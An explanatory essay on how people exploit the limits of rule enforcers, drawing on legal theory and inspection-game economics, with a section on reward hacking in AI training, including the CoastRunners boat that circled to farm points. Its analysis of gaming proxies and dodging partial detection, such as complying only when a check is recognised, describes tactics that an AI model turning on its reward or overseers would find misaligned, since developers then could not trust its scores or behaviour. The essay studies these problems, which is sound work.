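# Exploiting the Limits of Rule Enforcers, and the Same Problem in AI Training

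## Rules, their purposes and the limits of those who enforce them

Exploiting the limits of a rule enforcer means gaining from conduct that the enforcer would have stopped with more time, attention, understanding or power to punish. For example, a teacher can deal with one pupil who talks through a lesson, but when half the class is talking, the lesson would end before the teacher could work out who started it, who joined in and who was only answering. A contributor to Truth for Teachers, a website for schoolteachers, writes that teachers don't have time to pick out the ten or fifteen pupils who are ignoring the rules, so the whole class tends to lose a privilege, including the well-behaved pupils. Every pupil knows the rule, but the talkers are punished no more than the quiet ones because there are too many of them to sort out.

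A rule here is a stated requirement that someone applies to conduct, such as a teacher's ban on talking during the lesson. Its purpose is what the teacher made it to achieve, which the wording captures only in part. A pupil can obey the rule by sitting in silence and still learn nothing, and two others can break it by whispering usefully about fractions. An enforcer, such as a teacher, court, inspector or referee, checks conduct against the rule and attaches consequences. An enforcer's capacity is how much it can inspect, punish, understand or revise in a given time.

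Law has the same shortage on a larger scale. Enforcement takes resources and resources are limited, so, as Gilbert observed in *Insincere Rules* (2015), drivers pass a 65-mile-per-hour sign at 74 and workers now and then smoke where their managers forbid it. But some violations go unpunished for reasons unrelated to capacity. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer notes that American police typically leave drivers alone until they are at least ten miles per hour over the limit, and most drivers know it. Gilbert argues that a lawmaker may even post a limit of 45 to get people to drive at 55. Someone who drives at 55 on that road breaks the rule as written but serves its purpose and takes advantage of nobody. An unpunished violation exploits the enforcer's limits only if an enforcer with more capacity would have stopped it.

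### Why rules use imperfect proxies

Schauer compares two signs a highway department could put up to promote safety, "Drive Safely" and "Speed Limit 55". A careful driver doing 70 on an empty, dry road is driving safely, but an officer who stops her will still write a ticket under the speed limit. Another driver can do 55 in heavy rain, in a car that starts to shake at 50, without breaking the limit. The speed limit is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule-maker cares about. A rule is over-inclusive when its proxy covers conduct that doesn't harm the rule's purpose, and under-inclusive when the proxy fails to cover conduct that does. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign is both, because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, lets in a bear. Any general rule will be both to some degree.

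Montana once dropped its fixed speed limits and required only that driving be "reasonable and prudent". Drivers, police officers and judges had very different ideas of what that meant, and enforcement varied widely. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court struck the rule down as too vague.

An earlier article by Schauer, *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), looks at the same choice from the officer's side. Under a 55 limit, she only has to find out how fast the car was going. She has no power to decide what speed should be unlawful or who deserves to be excused. If her orders are to "ensure safe driving", she has to weigh everything relevant to safety in each case. Schauer describes rules as entrenched generalisations. They start from something roughly true, such as that people under sixteen are not responsible enough to drive, and the enforcer follows the generalisation even when it is false in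 a particular case.

Schauer concedes that following a rule even when it seems wrong produces some unjust and some silly results. But officials who may depart from a rule whenever it seems wrong will sometimes misjudge when it is wrong. He therefore compares the expected harm from following the rule with the expected harm from the mistakes officials make when they are free of it. In each case, the expected harm is the frequency of the mistakes multiplied by the harm they do. Schauer does not think this comparison always favours rules, because the result depends on who is deciding. "Drive Safely" would be a better instruction than a numerical speed limit for a wise official with unlimited time. Real officials lack that wisdom and time, which is a good part of the reason for posting a number, so the enforcer's limits shape the rule even before anyone tries to exploit them.

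The best-known example in this literature is a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park, which the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the words apply. Knowing the rule's purpose helps with that decision. If the park's managers wanted to protect pedestrians, bicycles probably stay out and baby carriages may come in. If they wanted quiet, there is little reason to exclude bicycles. The rule is then over-inclusive, since it bans silent electric cars, and under-inclusive, since it permits political rallies and loud radios.

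Lon Fuller, Hart's American contemporary, denied that a rule's application is certain even in its core cases. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, yet Fuller did not think it obvious that the rule should keep it out. The usual explanation, which Decision Science News sets out, is that the rule is meant to keep visitors safe and the truck endangers nobody. Fuller concluded that no one can tell whether a rule applies without asking what it is for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Fuller proved less than that. The truck is a troubling case only because the word "vehicle" already covers it; nobody would ask whether the rule bars a bed of poppies. For Schauer, then, the words do have meaning on their own, and Fuller showed that following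 that meaning can lead to a bad result. Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples, a ban on sleeping in a railway station. The ban is aimed at people who might live there, but a tired passenger breaks it by nodding off while he waits for a late train. An attendant can see that the passenger is asleep, but has to find out why he is there to tell whether the ban's purpose applies to him.

Courts, which have more time than station attendants, sometimes follow a rule's wording and sometimes its purpose. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* describes *United States v. Locke*, in which six Supreme Court justices enforced a requirement to file papers "prior to December 31" against people who had filed on December 31, although Congress had obviously meant to include that day. In *United States v. Kirby*, the Court excused a Kentucky officer who had literally obstructed the mail, because he had done it by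 arresting a mail carrier on a murder charge.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on regulating new technology, borrows three terms from AI safety research to distinguish what a rule-maker wanted, what they wrote and what resulted.

| Term | In an AI system | In law | On a road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal specification | The hypothetical description that would produce exactly what the designers want | The rule's purpose | People drive safely |
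| Design specification | The description the designers actually build from | The rule as written | Speed limit 55 |
| Revealed specification | The description that best fits how the finished system behaves | The rule's effects as officials interpret and enforce it | Many drivers keep to 64 or less |

The article calls a rule misspecified when its effects fail to serve its purpose. This can happen because the text is a poor proxy for the purpose, or because the enforcer is too limited to apply the text as written. These two causes correspond roughly to exploiting a rule's wording and exploiting its enforcer. Better drafting helps only with the wording. Even if 55 were the right speed limit for every car in all weather, it would do little on a road that nobody patrols.

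### Four limits on an enforcer

An enforcer's capacity can run out in four ways.

- Seeing: an enforcer cannot act on conduct that nobody detects. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement research* lists detection among the main difficulties of enforcing conservation rules, along with scarce resources and the ingenuity of offenders.
- Punishing: an enforcer who has seen a violation may still lack the means or the licence to do much about it. The teacher ran out of time, and, as Gilbert remarks, few judges would imprison someone for leaving a napkin in the park.
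- Understanding: working out what somebody did, and whether it was wrong, takes time and expertise. In its 2006 Term the United States Supreme Court received 8,922 appeals and petitions and decided 73 cases with full briefing, argument and opinions. Most of the others did not need that treatment, but the Court could not have given it to all of them.
- Revising: rules stay on the books while the world changes under them. A park rule may well be older than electric wheelchairs and camera drones, and until someone amends it the attendant has to make do with the word "vehicle".

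### Training by reward

AI developers also write down stand-ins for what they want and use an evaluator to check behaviour against them. They do this in reinforcement learning, a way of training an AI system by scoring what it does. The system, or model, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. It is given a task and produces an output, such as a move in a game, an answer or a piece of code. The evaluator, which can be a person, a program or another model, then gives the output a score, called the reward. After each batch of scores, a training algorithm adjusts the model's numbers to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely.

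Suppose a model writes eight programs for the same task and two of them pass the tests. Training then makes programs like those two slightly more probable. Over many thousands of rounds, behaviour that began as a rare accident can become what the model nearly always does. In the basic method, nobody shows the model a correct program or explains why the two passed, and training strengthens whatever scored well, regardless of why.

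Developers of language models use several kinds of evaluator, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Human judgement is expensive, so people do not usually score every output. Instead they compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. The main model then trains against those predictions. In symbols, training looks for the model π that maximises

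E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y the model's response and r(x, y) the reward, so that the first term is the average reward. D measures how far the model has drifted from π₀, a reference model that is usually its own starting point, and β sets the price of drifting. Without that penalty, training would be freer to wander into strange outputs that the reward model has never seen and scores badly. Some developers put an AI judge in the place of the human raters. For mathematics and programming they often use a verifier, an evaluator that returns only pass or fail, such as a set of software tests or a program that checks the final answer.

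Each of these is a proxy for what the developers want. People tend to approve of an authoritative tone and tidy formatting, and a reward model learns these preferences along with people's better reasons for approving. An AI judge has its own blind spots. Even a verifier, which looks more objective, gives a lucky guess the same mark as a sound derivation if it checks only final answers. Wang and colleagues write r* for the reward that would capture everything the developers want and r̃ for the reward the developers use. They call the difference, r* − r̃, the proxy gap.

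Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure. A strict definition cited by Wang and colleagues also requires that optimising the proxy make the true result worse. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) requires only that the system get its high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation rather than by accomplishing the task. A model that raises its scores this way while its real work stays just as poor is reward hacking only under the looser definition. Reward hacking is common under either definition. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that models frequently learn to exploit their proxies.

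OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what is now a textbook example, a small program trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race and used it as the reward. In training, the boat ended up circling in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its scores were on average 20 percent higher than those of human players.

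In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the problem to the targets, which they class as a shaping reward. Shaping means giving small rewards along the way, because a beginner learns very little from a reward that arrives only at the finish. Here the small rewards were worth more than finishing the race, so circling became the best available policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* argues more generally that every reward a designer adds for guidance is one more thing to exploit. Better training methods don't remove the problem. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weak algorithm might miss the loophole and settle for something closer to what the designer wanted, whereas a strong one finds it.

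CoastRunners counted the points correctly throughout. A more careful scorer using the same rule would have reached the same total, so the fault was in the rule's wording, and the case cannot show by itself that training an AI model resembles enforcing a rule with too few inspectors. The shortage of inspectors arises when the remedy is human feedback. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of it might have kept the boat from going round in circles, which is plausible because anyone watching would have seen the trouble within a lap or two. But nobody can watch everything a large language model produces in training, so developers hand most of the scoring to reward models, AI judges and verifiers.

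## Exploiting the wording of a rule and exploiting its enforcer

Exploiting the wording of a rule means gaining from conduct that satisfies the rule's words but defeats its purpose, as the boat in CoastRunners did. Exploiting the enforcer means gaining from conduct that an enforcer with more capacity would have stopped without any change to the wording. A pupil who pads an essay to reach a required 500 words is exploiting the wording, because the essay meets the requirement even if the teacher reads every line. Copying a friend's essay breaks the rule against copying, and a pupil who gets away with it because the teacher has 150 essays to mark by Monday is exploiting the enforcer.

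Hill's *Gaming the System* models the padding kind of exploitation with a club that admits members by application. The club's rules determine the set M of applications that succeed. The founders have a vaguer set in mind, G, which contains applications from the people they actually want. An unwanted applicant games the system by writing an application that is in M but not in G. Hill suspects that this is always possible, however much the club refines its rules.

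To describe exploiting the enforcer, we need one more set, A, which contains the applications that the club's panel accepts in practice. If a tired panel doesn't check references, it lets in some people who fail the rules, and their applications are in A but not in M. With unlimited time and understanding, the panel would make A match M again, but this would not bring M closer to G.

Most writing about loopholes is about the gap between M and G. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security technologist Bruce Schneier applies the computing term "hack" to any system of rules, including tax codes, sports and legislatures. He defines a hack as a clever, unintended exploitation that subverts a system's rules or norms at the expense of some other part of the system. Hacking differs from cheating, he says, because the hacker follows the rules. For example, someone discovered that a curved hockey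 stick made shots faster and more accurate, and the game more dangerous. No rule prohibited it because no one had thought of it. Similarly, technology companies combined Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to move profits to places with little or no tax. But some drafting errors can't be exploited. A typo in the 2017 American tax law classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families got unexpected bills of $10,000 or more. Schneier calls this a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody could use it to pay less tax.

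Volkswagen's emissions fraud, an example in Schneier's *When AIs Start Hacking*, doesn't fit that definition. The company's engineers programmed engines to recognise an emissions test and behave differently during it, and this went undetected for years. They were breaking the law, and they profited because regulators measured cars in the test and not on the road.

Exploiting an enforcer is meta-level exploitation because it targets the process that applies the rule, not the rule's content. Gilbert borrows a distinction from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen between conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, and decision rules, which tell officials what to do about people who misbehave. "Do not steal" is a conduct rule, and "punish theft unless the thief acted under duress" is a decision rule. Someone looking for a gap in the wording studies the conduct rule, while someone exploiting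 the enforcer studies how officials decide in practice, including which cases they open and how long they spend on each. People can also exploit the process that makes rules. Lobbyists slip exemptions into tax bills, sometimes without the sponsoring legislator noticing, and Schneier counts this as hacking the legislative process, not the tax code.

### The unlimited-capacity test

An agent is exploiting the enforcer if its gain would disappear once the enforcer had unlimited capacity and the rule's wording stayed the same. If the gain would remain and the conduct defeats the rule's purpose, the agent is exploiting the wording. An enforcer with unlimited capacity sees every act, understands it and imposes whatever penalty the rule already provides. It can't invent harsher penalties or amend the rule, because either would change the wording. A loophole is therefore still a fault in the wording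 even when it lasts because legislators lack the capacity to close it quickly.

Whether a driver who passes a 65-mile-per-hour sign at 74 is exploiting the enforcer depends on why the police are lenient. According to Schauer, American police usually allow drivers to exceed the limit by ten miles per hour. If she would get a ticket with a patrol car on every mile, she is exploiting the enforcer, but if the officers would let her go even with nothing else to do, she gains nothing from their shortage of time. The answer could differ between two counties with the same sign.

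A footballer who tugs an opponent's shirt while the referee is looking the other way is a simpler case. Nobody disputes the rule, and a referee who could watch every player at once would call the foul. A basketball player who fouls in plain view near the end of a game to stop the clock fits neither definition, because he has neither satisfied the wording of the rule nor escaped its enforcer. The referee calls the foul and the other side takes its free throws, but the fouling team may still come out ahead. Extra referees would make no difference, because the rule-makers set the penalty too low.

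Working to rule is a form of industrial action in which staff follow every regulation exactly, which greatly slows the work. Even an inspector with unlimited time would find nothing to punish. The staff can exploit the wording of the rules because managers had been relying on them to skip some steps.

The Soviet fractional-orbit missiles are harder to classify. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states agreed "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons", or to station such weapons in space in any other manner. That November, Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a missile that would travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls on its target. The new one would orbit only about 100 miles up, low enough to get past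 some early-warning radars, and a rocket would slow it down so that it fell before completing an orbit. McNamara told reporters that the Soviets had agreed not to put warheads in "full orbit", and that a fractional orbit was therefore not a violation (*News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967).

Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, objected in a memo the next day. He pointed out that the treaty does not mention a full orbit, and that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go all the way round, even if someone brings it down early. But he accepted that a vehicle without a warhead broke no rule, and American officials had no evidence that the test vehicles carried one.

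Even if the United States had had perfect radar and an inspector at every launch pad, it would have found unarmed vehicles in orbit and armed missiles on the ground, and the treaty prohibits neither. The Soviet Union would have kept its gain, so it was not exploiting the enforcer. The enforcer did have a serious weakness. *Bombs in orbit?*, in The Space Review, recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 1966 that the country could not verify whether weapons of mass destruction were in orbit. A state that hid a bomb in a satellite would have exploited that weakness, but the Soviet tests did not depend on it.

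Whether the Soviet Union exploited the treaty's wording depends on what the treaty was for. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* treats the missile as a plain loophole, which the two countries closed on paper in 1979 with a ban that named fractional orbital missiles. But Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, argued in a November 1967 memo that the treaty's drafters wanted to stop states from keeping bombs overhead in peacetime as a means of terror or blackmail, and had deliberately left out missiles that merely pass through space. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* defends this reading, arguing that a fractional orbital missile, like any other missile, would carry its warhead into space only in a war. If this reading is right, the treaty was never meant to cover such weapons, and the Soviet Union did not exploit a loophole.

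The American government had other reasons to prefer the lenient reading. It was planning its own nuclear-armed interceptors that would explode in space, and it wanted Soviet help to finish the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to The Space Review, the need for Soviet help mattered more than any close study of the text. Keeny's account of the purpose may still be correct, but it came from a government that stood to gain from it.

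Two American courts disagreed in much the same way about the purpose of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 when they considered the Rio, a portable music player. The Act required makers of digital audio recording devices to pay royalties and to build in a system that limits copying from copies. It covered devices that copy "digital musical recordings", which it defined as objects containing only sounds and material incidental to them. The Rio copied its files from a computer's hard drive, which also contains programs.

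The district court thought that excluding hard drives from the Act would "effectively eviscerate" it, since any manufacturer could escape it by passing the music through a computer. (*The Governance Misspecification Problem* attributes that remark to the appeal court, which was only quoting it.) According to a summary in the Internet Library, the district court held that the Act covered the Rio but declined to ban its sale. On appeal, Judge O'Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, wrote that the district court might be right about the consequences, but that the Act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole". He also found the Rio consistent with the Act's main purpose, which he took to be protecting people's right to copy music for private use. MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes for a copy-limiting system to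 read. Since the Rio could not pass its files on to another device, it allowed less copying than the Act's own system would have.

Both courts knew exactly what the Rio did, so more time or expertise would not have changed the outcome. The Rio's maker was therefore not exploiting the enforcer. It was exploiting the Act's wording if the Act was meant to limit serial copying, but not if the Act was meant to protect private copying.

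### Enforcers who may judge by purpose

Fixed wording settles what a rule is only if the enforcer has to follow it, and many enforcers are allowed to look beyond it. American courts refuse to enforce contract clauses that penalise a party for breaking the agreement. This protects people who sign such clauses without understanding them, but well-advised companies get round the ban by disguising the penalty as a bonus or an option to buy. *Rule Porousness and the Design of Legal Directives*, a 2008 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, says it is unclear whether these disguised penalties are lawful or courts are just reluctant to look past the form of a deal. At least some courts do look at the substance.

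The companies are exploiting the wording if the disguise makes the clause lawful, and the enforcer if the clause is still unlawful but a busy judge without commercial experience fails to recognise that it is. We can't tell which by imagining a judge with unlimited capacity unless we also specify what the judge is allowed to consider. The test therefore has to hold fixed both the rule's words and the enforcer's authority to interpret them.

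Rules like Schauer's "Drive Safely", at the far end of this range, state their own purpose. Nobody can satisfy "Drive Safely" while driving dangerously, so the wording leaves nothing to exploit. A driver can still benefit when an officer misjudges what is safe. Schneier holds that systems run on flexible norms are more vulnerable to hacking than systems with rigid rules, because they are more open to interpretation. If he is right, giving an enforcer more discretion moves the weakness from the rule's wording to the enforcer's judgment, and may make it larger.

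### Rules written with weak enforcement in mind

Rule-makers know that enforcers run short of time and money, and some may write their rules to allow for it. Gilbert calls a rule insincere when it requires something other than what its maker wants, like the limit of 45 that a legislature posts to get people to drive at 55. A simple model shows why this can work. A factory wants to pollute as much as it can. The government fines it m dollars for every unit of pollution, p, above a cap, l, and each enforcement action costs the government e dollars. Suppose the government acts only when the fine is larger than the cost, that is, when m(p − l) > e. The most the factory can emit without trouble is then

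p = l + e/m.

With a cap of 50 units, a fine of $1 for each unit over the cap and an enforcement cost of $10, the factory emits 60 units. A government that wants emissions of 50 can set the cap at 40. It could also raise the fine, since the excess, e/m, shrinks as the fine, m, grows, but law, politics and reluctant judges often keep penalties for small violations low. Gilbert mentions a New York street vendor who was fined $2,250 because a table was one inch too high and slightly too close to a shop door. Fines like that are hard to defend in public, and a stricter rule with moderate fines may attract less attention.

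Insincere rules can also work by deception. Suppose the only consequence of exceeding the cap of 50 is a court order to return to it. A government that wants 50 will seek the order fairly readily, so the factory would emit only 55. A government that prefers 60 has less to gain from an order that reduces emissions to 50, so a factory that knew this could emit 70. If the factory wrongly believes that the government wants 50, it emits 55, which is closer to 60 than 70 is. The bluff is risky because, if the factory sees through it, a government that wants 60 does worse with a cap of 50 than with a cap of 60.

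Insincere rules also fail when people obey them out of duty. If a legislature sets a speed limit of 45 because it wants people to drive at 55, dutiful drivers will still drive at 45. Staff who work to rule cause the same problem on purpose, by following to the letter a manual that managers never expected anyone to follow in full.

These rules are a problem for the unlimited-capacity test. An officer with unlimited time who enforced the 45 limit to the letter would ticket the driver doing 55, so under the test she is exploiting the enforcer, even though she is driving as the legislature hoped. The test goes wrong because the legislature chose the limit partly to allow for weak enforcement. In Gilbert's formula, if enforcement cost nothing, e would be zero and the government would set the cap at the level it wanted. When a rule-maker has already allowed for weak enforcement, it makes more sense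 to compare the conduct with what the rule-maker wanted than with the wording of the rule.

*Rule Porousness and the Design of Legal Directives* generalises the idea by treating rules as porous screens, which let some kinds of people through more than others. A city that wants to keep out everyone except construction workers could tell its guards to admit anyone who can lift a thirty-pound block, or it could build a wall and accept whoever is strong enough to climb it. A city that wanted lawyers should instead post guards who can be persuaded to let people in. Similarly, a moderate parking fine that doesn't rise for repeat offenders leaves illegal spaces to the delivery drivers who need them most, without the city having to identify them. In terms the note borrows from the legal scholar Robert Cooter, a porous rule looks like a sanction, which is meant to stop conduct, but works like a price,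 which people may pay to engage in it.

When officers catch only some violators, a standard formula in the economics of enforcement, which Gilbert also uses, sets the fine at h/d, the harm divided by the chance of detection. If a badly parked van does $5 of harm and wardens catch one in ten, the fine should be $50. A driver who escapes nine tickets and pays the tenth has then paid for all the harm and taken nothing from anyone. If the city sets the fine at $5, as though wardens caught everyone, the driver pays on average a tenth of the harm and is exploiting the shortage of wardens.

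A porous rule can just as easily let the wrong people break it. When witnesses are afraid to testify against violent gangs, the most dangerous criminals can break the law with the most confidence. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule objected similarly to the idea that governments should ban torture completely and trust interrogators to defy the ban in a real emergency. If such a ban deterred the right amount of torture, they wrote, it would be "a lucky coincidence". The note replies that a porous rule only has to do better than the available alternatives, which is fair, but it also concedes that few rules are porous by design.

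Using a gap that the rule-maker foresaw can therefore still be exploitation. Every legislature knows that some thefts will go unsolved, and economists of enforcement argue that some should, because catching every thief would cost more than it was worth. The legislature tolerates those thefts but doesn't want them, and the thief still profits from the shortage of police. The charge of exploitation fails only when the rule-maker wanted the conduct, as with the driver doing 55. It is hard to prove that the rule-maker wanted it, because a rule-maker who counts on some violations has good reason to keep quiet about it, and anyone who breaks a rule can claim that its makers wouldn't mind.

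### Defiance, bribery and honest mistakes

Open defiance and bribery resemble exploiting an enforcer's limits but work differently. A protester who drives a car into Hart's park and waits beside it for the police isn't relying on anyone's failure to notice, and her protest may even depend on an arrest. Bribery works on the enforcer's willingness to apply the rule and doesn't require any limit on its capacity, since an inspector with unlimited time can still take a bribe. The briber may, however, be relying on the limits of the inspector's supervisor, in which case the supervisor is the enforcer being exploited.

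An honest mistake is harder to distinguish from exploitation. A driver who misses the sign and does 74 benefits from the lack of police as much as one who checked for them first, and a patrol on every mile would catch them both. But only the driver who checked chose her speed because nobody was watching. Exploitation requires the agent's conduct to respond to the gap in enforcement, though the agent needn't understand the rule's purpose. Hill allows that people can game a system without understanding its objective, and training can produce a program that does the same, as it did in CoastRunners.

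## When violations can go unseen

An enforcer who can't watch everything leaves people with a gamble, and economists usually analyse it as one. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that a person commits an offence when he expects more from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. The American economist meant this to cover traffic violations and tax evasion as well as robbery and murder. In his view offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motives. For someone who cares only about the average result, a violation pays when

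g > d × F

where g is the gain, d the chance of punishment and F the penalty. If a violation gains 10 and the fine is 40, it pays whenever the chance of punishment is below one in four. People who dislike risk need a larger gain to be tempted.

The same inequality applies to firms, for which the gain is usually the money they save by not complying. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes, 1998), a review of environmental enforcement, explains that firms that can comply cheaply do so and the rest take the risk. An agency can bring more of them into line by raising either the chance of punishment or the fine. Raising the fine saves the expense of extra inspectors, and in theory an agency could inspect almost nobody and ruin the few it catches. One of the main arguments Heyes gives against this is that inspectors and their instruments make mistakes, so innocent firms would be punished. But inspection is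 expensive too. By one estimate he cites, preventing the spill of one more gallon of oil in American coastal waters cost $5.50 in 1986 dollars, of which $1.52 went on additional Coast Guard patrols.

Becker's inequality determines whether a firm will break a rule, but not by how much. A firm already over its pollution limit will keep increasing its pollution until the next unit would add more to its expected penalty than it would save. The size of the violation therefore depends on how fast the penalty rises with it. If a factory is fined 40 whether it exceeds the limit by one barrel or a hundred, the fine gives it no reason to stop at one.

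### The inspection game

So far we have treated the chance of punishment as a fixed number, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objects that police officers, unlike the weather, respond to how people behave. He calls the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. To avoid it, we need to model the inspector as a second player with his own incentives.

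Suppose, as before, that a violator gains 10 from a violation and the fine is 40. An inspection costs the inspector 2, and catching a violator is worth 8 to him. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Person violates | Person −30, inspector +6 | Person +10, inspector 0 |
| Person complies | Person 0, inspector −2 | Person 0, inspector 0 |

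No cell in this table is stable. If everyone complied, inspections would waste money, so the inspector would stop. People would then start to violate the rules, which would make inspections worthwhile again, and once inspections resumed, people would go back to complying. In the only stable outcome, the Nash equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with probabilities such that neither could do better by changing alone.

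Let y be the share of cases that the inspector checks, and x the share of people who violate. A violation earns 10 − 40y on average and compliance earns nothing, so everyone violates if y is below 1/4 and nobody does if it is above. An equilibrium is therefore possible only at y = 10/40 = 1/4. An inspection earns 8x − 2, which is zero when x = 2/8 = 1/4. In equilibrium, the inspector checks a quarter of cases and a quarter of people violate.

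Doubling the fine to 80 changes a violation's average earnings to 10 − 80y, which is zero when y = 1/8, so inspections fall by half. The inspector's calculation, 8x − 2, doesn't include the fine, so people still violate one time in four. The higher fine deters them at first, but the inspector then finds fewer violators and inspects less, and violations return to their earlier rate. The share of cases in which he catches a violator falls from one in sixteen to one in thirty-two.

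By the same logic, the way to reduce violations is to change the inspector's costs and rewards. If an inspection costs 1 instead of 2, the violation rate falls to one in eight. Tsebelis extends the argument to regulated industries, economic sanctions and managers who supervise subordinates, and concludes that harsher penalties in all these cases reduce monitoring without reducing misconduct.

### What the result depends on

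That conclusion depends on several assumptions. One is that the inspector's reward is unrelated to the fine. If he kept a share of each fine, and his reward doubled to 16 along with the fine, violations would fall to one in eight. Another is that the fine is larger than the gain from a violation, since otherwise everyone would violate even under constant inspection.

A more important assumption is that the inspector can't commit himself in advance. If he could credibly promise to check 26 randomly chosen cases in every 100, a violator would lose 0.4 on average, so nobody would commit a violation. With a fine of 80, checking 13 in 100 would have the same effect, so the higher fine would halve the number of inspections needed. An inspector who is rewarded only for catches has no reason to keep such a promise, because his inspections would find nothing. A government that cares about preventing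 violations might gladly pay for those inspections.

*Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) shows that Tsebelis's result fails when the policy-maker moves first. Tsebelis thought it would hold even then, because the police would relax once the public obeyed, but police who are bound by a commitment can't relax. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also find that when both sides move at once, the result holds only if the players choose among separate options, such as speeding or not speeding, and only for small enough changes in the payoffs.

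Commitment works less well when inspections can run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than days to cover and faces someone who can count his visits. Suppose he has one inspection for three days, and the other person wants to commit a single violation that gains 10 if unseen and loses 30 if caught. Under the paper's formulas, the inspector checks on the first day with a chance of one in six. If he still has his inspection on the second day, he uses it with a chance of one in five, and otherwise he saves it for the third. The first-day chance can be lower than one in four, the level at which a violation would break even if there were only one day, because a violator who waits may see the inspection used up and get a day with no risk.

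Under this plan, the person obeys until the inspector has used his inspection, then violates. Two-thirds of the time, the inspector waits until the last day and the person never violates. The rest of the time, he inspects earlier and leaves at least one day free for violations. He never catches anyone, and a record of his visits would show perfect compliance.

Experiments support part of the theory. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play a version of the game in a Leipzig laboratory. Half of them could steal money that another participant had earned in a quiz, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft gained 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the others. In equilibrium, inspections would drop from 83 percent to 20 percent under the harsher punishment,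 and thefts would stay at 50 percent. Inspections did drop, but by less than predicted, and thefts dropped too. The pattern was the same whichever punishment came first.

The experimenters conclude that punishment deters because people aren't as strategic as the theory assumes. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, adds that people learn only slowly in these situations. Each participant played only fifteen rounds under each punishment, so thefts might have gradually risen again over months or years. The experiment does show that a higher fine can reduce theft for a while, which may be enough for a legislature.

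Some field studies find that harsher punishment reduces crime and others find no effect. Tsebelis counts this lack of clear evidence as indirect support for his model, but the support is weak because studies would also find little effect if offenders didn't know what the penalties were.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) presents a model in which the fine does affect crime, without assuming any strategic skill. Citizens and inspectors copy whoever did better, and because the population is limited in size, chance eventually drives one behaviour out. Crime tends to die out when fines are high or barely above the gain from crime, and does best when they are in between. When inspectors are extremely rare, the fine stops mattering, and the outcome depends on how common crime is at the start compared with the ratio of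 inspection cost to reward, which is one in four in the example above. If crime starts below that level, it takes over completely, because inspecting costs more than it earns and the inspectors stop. The model exaggerates this effect, since a behaviour that nobody practises can never return in it, whereas a real agency could start inspecting again.

### Three ways to profit from partial detection

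In the equilibrium of the inspection game, a violation earns nothing on average because the inspector checks just often enough to cancel the gain. A violator profits only if the gain is unusually large or the odds are better than the inspector intended. Some violators accept the odds, some move their violations to places that are rarely checked, and some comply only when they recognise a check.

Accepting the odds means violating as usual and paying the occasional fine. If the inspector checks one case in four and fines violators 40, the expected fine is 10, so a firm that saves 20 by violating still gains on average, while ordinary firms that save 10 break even. If checks are less frequent, the ordinary firms gain too. Heyes reports an official American estimate that 65 percent of regulated sources of air pollution may have been breaking their limits. Agencies' own figures tend to look better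 because they count a firm as compliant until someone establishes that it isn't, so an agency that inspects less will tend to publish higher rates of compliance. In 1979 government auditors examined sources that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had listed as meeting air standards and found that only 3 percent of them did.

When inspection rates vary from place to place, a firm can gain by moving its violations to where the rate is below average. Suppose a violation gains the firm 10 and the fine is 40. An inspector visits the firm's main warehouse on 40 days in 100 and its smaller one on 10, an average of 25. If the inspector visited each warehouse on 25 days, the expected fine would cancel the gain. But a violation in the smaller warehouse still gains 10 and costs only 4 in expected fines.

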